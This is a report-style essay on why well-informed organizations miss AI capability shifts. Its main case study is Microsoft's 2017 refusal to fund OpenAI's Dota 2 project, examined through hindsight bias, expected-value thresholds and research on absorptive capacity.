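# Why well-informed organizations miss AI capability shifts they could see coming

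## What it means to miss a change that could be seen coming

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange with chief executive Satya Nadella, that dismissing AI systems built to play games had been a mistake. This fits a familiar pattern in the history of technology and military intelligence, in which an organization has evidence of a coming change and the expertise to read it, but still responds late. Elsewhere in AI, a founder of DeepMind, a leading laboratory in London, doubted language models, and Google built chatbots but did not release them. AI laboratories, outside evaluators and governments now face the same difficulty with AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks.

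In this report, a *capability shift* is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to alter what an organization should do. A *signal* is evidence, available at the time, that a capability shift is under way.

### The AI behind the story

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters automatically. In *reinforcement learning*, the program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. Nobody has to show it the right move. Games suit this method because a computer can easily play them millions of times and the score is unambiguous.

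By 2015 DeepMind had used a single learning method on 49 Atari video games, giving the network only the screen pixels and the score. It scored at least three quarters as high as a professional tester on 29 of them. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one at the board game Go. In April 2019 a system from OpenAI, then a small lab, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a fast team game in which players see only part of the map. The system had practiced against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

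An observer could read these results in two ways. The victories might not carry over to other tasks, because most useful work lacks the fixed rules and perfect scoring of a game. Or the games mattered little, and the important result was that general methods kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power.

A *language model* learns from text by predicting missing words. Doing that well requires learning grammar, facts and something about how arguments are structured. In 2017 Google researchers published the *transformer*, a network design in which every word in a passage can draw information directly from the other words, with learned weights setting how much each one counts. Earlier designs processed a sentence one word at a time, but the transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits the chips that do the computing. OpenAI used it in 2018 for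 GPT, which predicts the next word and can therefore write text. Google used it the same year for BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides and is better suited to tasks such as matching a search query to a page. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

That growth reflects *scaling*, which means enlarging the model, the amount of text and the computing power together. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers measured the effect. The model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the error by about a tenth, across many orders of magnitude. The curve does not predict which practical abilities will appear at which point, and much of the later disagreement was about that. OpenAI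 eventually combined the two lines of work, using reinforcement learning with scores based on people's ratings of answers to help turn a GPT model into the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

### Five steps from signal to response

An organization goes through five steps to change in response to a published result: noticing the signal, interpreting it, weighing it against other concerns, funding a response, and acting. Failure at any step can produce the same late response. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are an unusually well-documented example from outside AI, because *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, traces what US agencies had known and done beforehand.

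| Step | How it fails | What happened before September 11, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | The evidence never comes together in front of anyone who could recognize it | No intelligence document that the Commission saw described al Qaeda as an organization before 1999; it had formed in 1988 |
| Interpreting | People see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion | In August 1999 aviation security analysts considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely, since it would leave no chance to bargain for prisoners |
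| Valuing | People read the evidence correctly but rank it too low | A week before the attacks Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, was still pressing colleagues to decide whether al Qaeda was a major threat |
| Funding | The issue ranks high, but staff and money do not follow | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a strategic assessment branch in July 2001, struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and saw its new chief start work on September 10 |
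| Acting | Means exist, but nobody has the authority or a plan to use them | In a 1998 exercise about a hijacked jet, Pentagon officials could send up fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president |

The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman had already proposed a shorter sequence of recognition, prioritization and mobilization, which West summarizes in *Best In Brief*. The longer sequence is more useful for AI because it separates seeing a result from understanding it, and having a budget from using it. These failures also need different remedies, since hiring more analysts does not help an organization whose analysts were right but whose executives could not agree to act.

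### When a miss is avoidable

Being late is not by itself a fault. A failure to respond counts here as an *avoidable miss* only if three things are true:

1. The evidence was at hand.
2. Someone read it correctly at the time.
3. An affordable response existed.

Three other situations look similar from the outside. One is true surprise, when there is no signal to read. On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. It had come from the direction of the sun, where telescopes on the ground could not see it, and no observatory had detected it.

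A reasonable bet that lost is harder to recognize. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), a study of how people assign legal blame, uses a hypothetical example. A city has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it through the winter, in case ice or debris collects underneath and causes a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage. Under a standard legal rule, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so the operator is worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. An engineer advises the city to consider an operator. The city declines, and that winter a loose barge jams under the bridge and floods a bakery. The city had evidence and a warning, but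 given the odds the precaution was arguably not worth its price. "Affordable", in the third part of the test, therefore has to mean cheap relative to the expected loss as people could have estimated it then, not just that the organization could have found the money.

Deliberate restraint is different again, since the organization understands the change and chooses to hold back. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including pioneers of the technique, publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until the hazards had been assessed. To an outsider counting experiments, a laboratory that complied would have looked the same as one that had failed to see what the technique could do. The outsider could distinguish them only with a record from the time of the laboratory's reasons. Reasons offered years later are weak evidence,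 because it is more flattering to say you were careful than to admit you missed the change.

### Signals, noise and predictable surprises

The first part of the test, that the evidence was at hand, is harder to apply than it looks. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in 1941, distinguishes *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. American officials knew that an attack was coming but thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. They had also intercepted messages that, in retrospect, showed Japanese interest in Hawaii. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is perfectly clear after the event, but beforehand "it is obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". The 9/11 Commission quoted this passage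 as a caution to itself. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculation among tens or hundreds of thousands of reported threats.

Bazerman and Watkins took a sterner view in a 2004 book on what they called *predictable surprises*. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* restates their definition as events that catch an organization off guard even though its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate the events and their consequences. Bazerman counts September 11 as one. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane and, by Bazerman's account, tried to turn it into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower. Government reports had described lax screening at American airports. Bazerman attributes the failure to act on such knowledge to psychological, organizational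 and political causes, and warns against settling on only one. The psychological causes include unrealistic optimism, a preference for the status quo and reluctance to invest now in preventing a harm that nobody has yet experienced.

Bazerman also concedes that arguably no one could have known that terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. This narrows the disagreement with Wohlstetter a good deal. The evidence supported the general claim that people willing to die meant to kill many Americans at home and that aviation was a weak point. A national intelligence estimate had said much the same in 1995. The evidence did not support a prediction of the actual plot, and even Clarke, who was more alarmed than most, wrote of hundreds of deaths, not thousands. So anyone who calls a miss avoidable has to state what the organization should have foreseen, and in how much detail.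 Blaming a company for not expecting language models to improve with size is easier to justify than blaming it for not expecting one particular chatbot to become a mass product within weeks.

The definition of a predictable surprise has a weakness, though. It depends on whether leaders had the necessary information, and whoever decides what was "necessary" already knows what happened.

### Hindsight bias

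Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and research on it grew partly out of work on Pearl Harbor. In the *Hindsight bias* chapter of *Judgment and Decision Making*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff names Wohlstetter's book on the attack as a strong influence.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiment. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the result. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told it had happened gave it 57.2%.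 For a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, the estimates were 21.3% and 38.4%. Across four stories and 24 such comparisons, students always gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Being told an outcome also changed which facts the students thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were given no outcome rated it 4.28, and those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78.

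Trying to set the known result aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new students to answer as if they did not know the result, they still overestimated the likelihood of the reported outcome by 9.2 points on average. Another group had to guess how students who did not know the result had answered, a task very close to a historian's. They overestimated by 8.7 points.

The groups were small, often about 20 people, and later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. The size of the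 bias in this task is therefore uncertain. The evidence that the bias exists comes from a much wider body of work, in which the studies of legal blame are the closest to the question here.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested their drawbridge case on 76 Stanford students. Of those deciding before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who heard the same evidence as a trial after the flood, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge's instruction to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes made no difference (56% found the city liable with the instruction and 58% without it). *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, from Palo Alto University, describes a study in which professional judges who knew of the harm thought it more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also reports no discernible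 benefit from warning people about the bias, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help.

This is why the test needs its second part. Anyone who knows that language models became important can go back to the papers of 2018 and find evidence that seems obvious, and good intentions won't remove that impression. A document dated from the time, by someone who drew the right conclusion, avoids this problem because its writer did not know the outcome. It shows that a person could reach the conclusion from the evidence then available.

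An internal document that predicted the change does not show that colleagues should have agreed with it. People in a large organization make many different predictions, and someone will usually turn out to be right, if only by luck. The document is stronger evidence if later events bore out its reasons and its writer was not issuing new warnings every month. The surviving record is also patchy, because companies rarely publish their internal arguments. Scott's email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Quartz reported. He wrote it after language models had shown what the game-players' computing systems were good for, so his admission is partly hindsight. Calling Microsoft's dismissal an avoidable miss would require evidence that a colleague saw the value of the game-playing work while it was still only about games.

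## Why Microsoft turned down OpenAI's game-playing research

Between August 2017 and January 2018, senior Microsoft executives argued by email about whether to pay for OpenAI's work on the game Dota 2, and eventually refused. None of them knew what language models would become, so their messages are better evidence than Scott's 2019 admission of what a well-informed company could see at the time. The emails became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the lab and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

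### The 2016 computing deal

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it named Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Nadella wrote to his staff within hours to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft, according to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. OpenAI mattered to Microsoft at that point mostly as a possible customer. Microsoft rents out computing power through a cloud service called Azure, which was then five years old and trying to catch up with Amazon's. An internal slide deck from August 2016 listed what Azure would gain by winning OpenAI over. It would take a prominent customer from Amazon, reach new developers and startups, and get a "halo effect" for its new GPU service. (GPUs are chips, originally made for graphics, that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks.)

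Amazon was selling OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same $10 million, and the two announced their partnership that November. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the executives' emails about the terms. OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for each GPU, against a list price of $1.15, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years. OpenAI was on course to use up the computing in half that time.

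Training AI to play Dota 2 took a great deal of computing. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, emailed Musk that every Dota experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores. Those experiments used the simpler one-on-one version of the game, and the full five-on-five version would need experiments at least ten times larger. OpenAI (2024) later published the email as part of its defense against Musk. Also in June 2017, Musk telephoned Nadella and asked for 10,000 servers with the newest GPUs.

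### The request for $300 million

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat a leading professional at one-on-one Dota 2. Nadella sent his congratulations that day. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI with Musk, replied later that month, proposing that OpenAI and Microsoft form a joint team to take on the five-player game. He predicted major breakthroughs, estimated that the computing would cost about $300 million at list prices, and said OpenAI could pay for some of it but not much.

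Jason Zander, the head of Azure, was at first willing to go ahead if the deal broke even, or if the loss was small enough to count as marketing. Then his staff worked out the cost. Microsoft would lose about $150 million on top of the existing contract, and Zander told Nadella that this made the deal "a non-starter". (The $300 million is what an ordinary customer would have paid for the computing. The $150 million is Azure's estimate of its own loss.)

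According to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, Zander would have changed his mind if the deal had directly brought in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft could not win more efficiently in some other way. Azure would then recover its loss if it kept 30% of that revenue as profit. The calculation gave no value to anything OpenAI's researchers might discover.

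After Brett Tanzer, an Azure vice president, gave Altman the bad news, Altman made a smaller proposal. OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for another $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits to support the Dota project. Xbox was interested but would not cover the cost.

By January 2018 Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. He had also noticed that OpenAI's people had been visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. On January 10 Nadella put the question to his senior staff again.

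### Who said no, and why

| Group or person | Reason for refusing |
| --- | --- |
| Public relations and marketing | They took earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that Microsoft did not want to promote "machines beating humans" |
| Azure (Zander and Tanzer) | The loss was too large |
| Xbox | It liked the partnership but would not pay for it |
| The AI team's leader, Harry Shum | He had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough, and he suspected that rivalry with DeepMind lay behind the gaming work |
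| Kevin Scott | He saw little marketing benefit so far, and thought OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" |
| Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist | He wanted AI that extends human abilities, and thought OpenAI meant the Dota matches to show that AI could crush people |

Most of these people were judging something other than the research itself. Public relations was applying a rule about the company's image, which served as an information filter (a rule for deciding what matters), and Zander thought his colleagues were being "overly literal" about it. Xbox was protecting its budget and had no obvious reason to spend $50 million on work that might instead benefit Azure or Microsoft's search engine. When a funding request passes from one division to the next, it can fail even if the company as a whole would gain.

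Microsoft also had an in-house research group, which had announced AI breakthroughs for more than a decade in areas such as transcribing speech and recognizing objects in images. But three employees told The Information that the company was slow to turn such results into products, and Nadella often complained to colleagues about this. Despite its research record, Microsoft may still have had something to learn from OpenAI about building large systems.

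Scott and Shum did assess OpenAI's technical claims, but they concentrated on the boldest one. Musk had been telling people that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Scott was "highly skeptical" that this was imminent, and Shum agreed. They were right, since no such breakthrough followed in the next few years. But Microsoft could have got its money back from a much more modest advance, such as a better way of training large models or a feature that improved search. Someone could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had almost no chance of reaching AGI but quite a good chance of producing a useful advance.

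### What Nadella and Zander noticed

Nadella's email showed more interest than the replies. He wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI at a level that no Microsoft team or outside partner had reached. In a passage quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026), he also wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it would help Microsoft if OpenAI shared it. He had noticed OpenAI's progress and asked for help interpreting it, but the replies were mostly about price and AGI.

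Zander wrote that if Microsoft refused, the worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticize Microsoft as it left, and then produce "some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". He argued that Microsoft should be convinced, before walking away, that OpenAI would not create anything that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage. This was a much better test than the $500 million in extra sales, because it depended on the value of the research.

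In August he had also told Nadella that the scale of the Dota project would be "a good forcing function for the fleet". To serve a customer that large, Azure would have to learn to buy, connect and run far more GPUs than it was used to. No one had to predict a chatbot to see this, and it comes closer than anything else in the emails to what Scott would later regret.

Neither man explained why methods developed for a game should work elsewhere, but Sutskever, at OpenAI, had an explanation. He told Musk in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to link hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors, which let them run, in about the same time, an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle. He estimated that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had therefore grown by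 a factor of 10 to 100. A month later he argued that slow computers might have caused earlier failures in AI, and that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware.

Later events bore out much of this reasoning, but Sutskever sent it to Musk and to colleagues at OpenAI. Altman's pitch to Nadella gave much less detail, promising breakthroughs at a very high cost. The person who read the evidence most clearly worked for the organization asking for money. Microsoft's executives had good reason to discount even a full version of the argument, since every lab seeking computing power has an incentive to say that computing power is what matters.

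### What Scott later said Microsoft had missed

Seventeen months later, on June 12, 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, his reasons for taking OpenAI seriously. In the emails between Nadella and Scott, the regret about games is brief, and most of the unredacted text is about infrastructure.

To train a large neural network, engineers have to divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, keep every chip supplied with data, combine the results continually, and carry on when a machine fails. This takes data centers, computer networks, compilers and programming frameworks, and Scott listed all of these among the things that the leading labs' ambition was improving. Very little of this engineering depends on whether the neural network learns from a game or from sentences, so a lab that had built such systems to win at games could start on language with much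 of the hard engineering done. Scott began to worry when the labs did this and produced language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate".

Scott's main example was BERT-large, Google's 340-million-parameter language model. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still took about six months to train the model because, Scott wrote, its infrastructure was not up to the task. Google had trained the original in four days on 64 of its own chips, so nearly all of Microsoft's six months must have gone into learning how to train it. Google had also had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, which by Scott's reckoning gave Google a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Customers could already see the effects, as Google had just gained 10 percentage points on one measure Microsoft used to compare how well search engines answered questions.

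Scott described Microsoft as "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He thought its specialists in search, vision and speech were very good, but the core deep learning teams, which trained large neural networks, were small and had grown used to modest ambitions. More money would not close the gap at once, because the teams would still have to learn to work at a larger scale.

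The email is limited evidence about games. Scott was arguing for a large investment, which gave him a reason to stress how far behind Microsoft was. He also grouped three labs with different histories. OpenAI and DeepMind had trained game-playing systems on a huge scale, but BERT came from language researchers at Google, whose chips and data centers also served search and many other products. Microsoft's trouble with BERT is strong evidence that it was bad at large training runs, but does little to show that games had made Google good at them. Microsoft could have gotten practice through Dota or by training larger models of its own.

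### The $1 billion investment

Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that Scott's email explained why he wanted to do the deal and why he would make sure the infrastructure staff delivered. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion.

By then, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Hood said the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies, and she expected most of the money to come from Azure sales. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial license to its technology. Because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the partners' capital, it could also block major decisions such as a merger.

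Scott told the jury that most people at Microsoft were still "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Nadella testified that Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead. Nadella said he and Scott went ahead because they thought transformers and large language models were more promising than the other approaches of the time.

That was a different bet from the one Microsoft had refused. When Altman asked for help with a game in August 2017, OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. Scott and Nadella sensibly changed their minds after the evidence changed. Whether they should have said yes earlier depends on the odds of success and on what Microsoft would have received in return.

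### When a long shot is worth paying for

The rule for precautions in the drawbridge case works for long shots too. Suppose a project costs C whether or not it succeeds, has a probability p of succeeding, and brings a benefit B if it does. It is worth funding when p × B is greater than C, or in other words when:

p > C/B

For the Dota request, C is the $150 million that Zander expected Azure to lose.

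| Benefit if the project succeeds (B) | Chance of success needed (C/B) |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 15% |
| $5 billion | 3% |
| $20 billion | 0.75% |

An executive who gave the project a 5% chance of success should have refused if success was worth $1 billion and agreed if it was worth $5 billion. Doubting that a project will work is therefore not enough reason to turn it down. In the last row of the table, even someone 99% sure of failure could have reason to pay.

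The rule compares averages, which suits an organization that can afford to lose its investment. Microsoft could, because it earned more than $20 billion in its 2017 financial year. C and B must also be in the same year's money. If Microsoft wanted a 10% annual return, $20 billion received after eight years would have been worth about $9.3 billion at the start, and the threshold would rise to 1.6%.

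It is hard to choose B without using what happened later. TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth $228 billion, about 17 times what it had invested. Using that figure as B would lower the threshold to about 0.07% and make almost any request seem worth granting, but nobody could have justified it in 2017. Even in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion in a memo to the board. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella confirmed Smith's figure and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

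A second problem with the $228 billion is that Microsoft got the stake even after saying no. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud but still signed an exclusive deal with Microsoft in 2019. The benefit of agreeing in 2017 was therefore only what an early yes would have added. If a partnership is worth V and the chance of getting the same partnership later is q, an early yes adds (1 − q) × V. For a partnership worth $20 billion with a 75% chance of getting it later, the benefit is $5 billion, and the threshold is 3% instead of 0.75%.

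The executives' worry about Amazon was about q. If OpenAI had signed an exclusive deal with a competitor in 2018, refusing would have hurt Microsoft far more. Scott thought OpenAI's credibility among AI researchers was growing very fast, so he had some reason to think the chance might not come again, though it did, partly through luck.

The formula also leaves out the experience Microsoft missed by waiting. Its engineers could have spent that year and a half learning to run very large training jobs. Judging by Scott's account of the BERT episode, missing that experience may have been the most damaging result of the refusal.

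### The offer that Microsoft let drop

Nadella and Scott both objected to the terms as well as the price. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing it could use in its own work. B counts only the benefit to Microsoft, so these terms greatly raised the threshold. If OpenAI had made a discovery worth $20 billion and Microsoft had captured 5% of it, B would have been $1 billion, and the project would have needed a 15% chance of success to be worth funding. Few people in 2017 could have defended odds that good for a project about a video game, so it was reasonable for Microsoft to refuse the first request on the terms offered.

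Altman's second offer is harder to dismiss.

| Proposal | Cost to Microsoft | What Microsoft would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Dota team, August 2017 | A loss of about $150 million | Publicity, a very large Azure customer and some part in the research |
| Xbox partnership, before January 2018 | $35 million to $50 million in credits | Shared technology and intellectual property |
| Investment, July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for another | A commercial license, exclusive cloud rights and a veto over major decisions |

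At $50 million, the threshold is 5% for a benefit of $1 billion and 1% for a benefit of $5 billion. The offer also addressed Nadella's complaint that Microsoft got nothing back. According to PC Gamer, Altman had already made the offer when Nadella complained in January. Xbox had declined to pay, and the executives went back to discussing whether to continue what Shum called an "undifferentiated GPU deal".

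The importance of Microsoft's refusal can be overstated, because Altman's offer to share technology was vague and OpenAI already published much of its research. A license to a Dota program would not have taught Microsoft to train BERT. To learn that, Microsoft would have needed its own engineers inside the project, working on the training software. Altman had proposed a joint team in August, so Microsoft could have tried to negotiate such an arrangement. It could not have bought a stake, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

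Horvitz did call Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, and suggest collaborating instead on AI that extends human intellect. Brockman was friendly but did not seem very interested. Horvitz was asking OpenAI to change the goal of its research, but Microsoft mainly needed access to the methods.

There is a fair case that Microsoft made an avoidable mistake, but it is narrower than the usual story. Microsoft had evidence that a small lab was training systems on a scale its own teams were not attempting, and Nadella and Zander each saw part of why that mattered. The company could have afforded to offer tens of millions of dollars in credits in exchange for a place on OpenAI's engineering team. The weak point in this case is that nobody knows whether OpenAI would have agreed. If Microsoft had made the offer and been turned down, it would have had little to blame itself for.

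### The cost of false alarms

The reasoning that would have led Microsoft to fund OpenAI's Dota research would also have led it to fund other impressive AI demonstrations, which were common, and many of them led nowhere. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its hardware was designed to search chess positions and had little use outside chess. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company built a health business around the name, spent billions of dollars on acquisitions for it, and sold most of its assets in 2022.

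OpenAI's own predictions were of mixed accuracy. In July 2017 Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and convincing chatbots would exist. The chatbots arrived roughly on time, but the theorems and competitions took longer, and robotics was nowhere near solved by 2020. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017, but it remained unsolved for years.

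Sutskever made these forecasts in the same weeks as his mostly correct argument about large experiments. An outsider who believed all of it would have invested heavily in robotic hands. The outsider's best hope was to examine the reasons for each prediction, but even that would not have helped much, because Sutskever's case for robotics relied on the same faith in faster hardware as his case for everything else.

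Suppose a company agreed to every request like Altman's, and each cost $150 million and had a 3% chance of producing $5 billion. The company would break even on average, but after funding 20 of them it would have spent $3 billion, with a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none had succeeded. Few executives would keep their jobs long enough for the successes to cover the losses.

Every false alarm that an organization acts on takes chips and engineers, as well as money, away from other work. Nadella testified that Microsoft's later investment in OpenAI was a "one-way door", because the company could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Its own AI teams had to do without scarce computing power. In 2017, supporting OpenAI's game-playing research might have taken resources from Microsoft's own language research.

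### Why the surviving stories mislead

If a company received 100 of these requests and turned them all down, it would miss three successes on average. It would save $15 billion and miss out on $15 billion, so its policy would be neither good nor bad. But each missed success would become a well-known story about a $5 billion blunder, quoting skeptical emails, and nobody would write about the 97 correct refusals. A reader who saw only the three stories would conclude that the company's executives were blind, even though the same executives, giving the same reasons, were right 97% of the time.

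This is *selection bias*, a distortion that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the ones they don't. Microsoft's emails about OpenAI are interesting because OpenAI succeeded. If the lab had run out of money in 2019, as it might have, Scott's remark about undifferentiated GPUs would look shrewd.

GeekWire notes that the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit made public in early 2026 were a partial record chosen to support his claims. Musk's side wanted to use the January 2018 emails to argue that Microsoft invested only once it saw a chance of profit. That gave them reason to choose messages about money and publicity over any careful technical memo on reinforcement learning. The executives may therefore have thought harder about the research than the exhibits suggest. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, to show that Musk had wanted a profit-making company too. The case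 ended without a verdict on its merits because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

The two kinds of document sometimes conflict. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* reports that, according to Musk's lawyers, Nadella agreed to provide extra discounted computing when Musk phoned him in 2017. In his own email after the call, Musk wrote only that Nadella had promised to discuss the idea with his cloud team and that he thought there was a good chance they would do it. The email is the better evidence because Musk wrote it at the time, for colleagues who needed to know the status of the request.

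Press accounts add small errors. Sherwood News at first attributed Zander's warning about a "big new innovation" to Horvitz, then corrected it. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, suggests that Scott regretted dismissing DeepMind's work on Go, but in the email Scott was talking about all the labs that had competed to produce "the most impressive game-playing stunt". That includes OpenAI's Dota project, which Scott had personally argued against paying for. Much of the rest of his email is still blacked out.

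To find out whether Microsoft was bad at judging such proposals or just unlucky with this one, a researcher would need to examine the other requests of similar size that reached its executives in those years. Those should include projects that Microsoft funded and later abandoned, and projects it refused that came to nothing.

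## How established knowledge hides a new kind of advance

Microsoft's own AI research should have made it easier for the company to judge OpenAI's. This is a standard argument for keeping a research department in a field where most discoveries happen elsewhere, and some evidence supports it. Yet technically strong companies have repeatedly examined a rival's advance and failed to see what was new about it. Two papers in the same 1990 issue of a management journal help explain how both can be true.

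### How a company's research helps it learn from others

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in, and put it to commercial use. It argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, because people learn new things by linking them to old ones. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language.

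On this view, a research budget pays for discoveries and for a staff who can tell which of other people's discoveries matter. Such a staff is most useful early on, when a technology has produced only intermediate results and an outsider can't tell whether they are leading anywhere. This benefit also explains why some companies pay for basic research that competitors can read for free. Their scientists may not make the big discovery, but the company can respond quickly when somebody else does.

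Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers, using spending data from 1975 to 1977. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. University physics, for instance, takes more work to apply than advice from an equipment supplier. The results mostly fit. When research managers rated a basic science one point more relevant to their industry, on a seven-point scale, research spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales. For an applied science, it was lower by 0.08%. Computer science was the exception. It counted as applied, but spending was higher where managers rated it more relevant, as with the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the field was moving so fast that firms needed more research to keep up.

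This evidence is indirect, though. It shows that companies spent money as if research helped them learn, but it cannot show whether the companies that spent more recognized outside advances sooner.

### When expertise stops helping

Cohen and Levinthal also describe conditions under which the benefit disappears. The most severe is *lockout*. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the people who could tell it that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to start again. If it eventually notices, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Each decision can be reasonable given what the company knows, which makes lockout hard to detect from inside.

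It is also risky for everyone in a research group to know the same things. Shared knowledge lets members communicate quickly, but a group with its own specialized language may find it hard to use ideas expressed any other way. Cohen and Levinthal think this can produce the "not invented here" syndrome, in which engineers resist ideas from outside. They cite earlier research showing that project teams talked less to outsiders the longer they had been together.

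A company can also rely too much on one well-informed person to follow outside developments and pass on what matters. This works when it is obvious who needs each piece of news, but during rapid change it often isn't. A result about video games might matter most to the people who design data centers, and the person following the news may never think to tell them. Even when the news is passed on well, the people who receive it need enough background to understand it.

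None of this explains why some companies fail even though they have current experts in the right field and are already spending heavily on the new technology. The second 1990 paper is about these failures.

### Components and architecture

In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) begin by distinguishing a product's parts from the way they work together. Their example is a room fan, whose main components are a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing. Designing a fan takes *component knowledge*, such as how to build a quiet motor, and *architectural knowledge*, such as how the size of the motor limits the shape of the blade.

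An invention can make one kind of knowledge obsolete, or both, or neither, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples below are changes that a maker of large ceiling fans might face.

| Type of innovation | Ideas behind the components | Links between components | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
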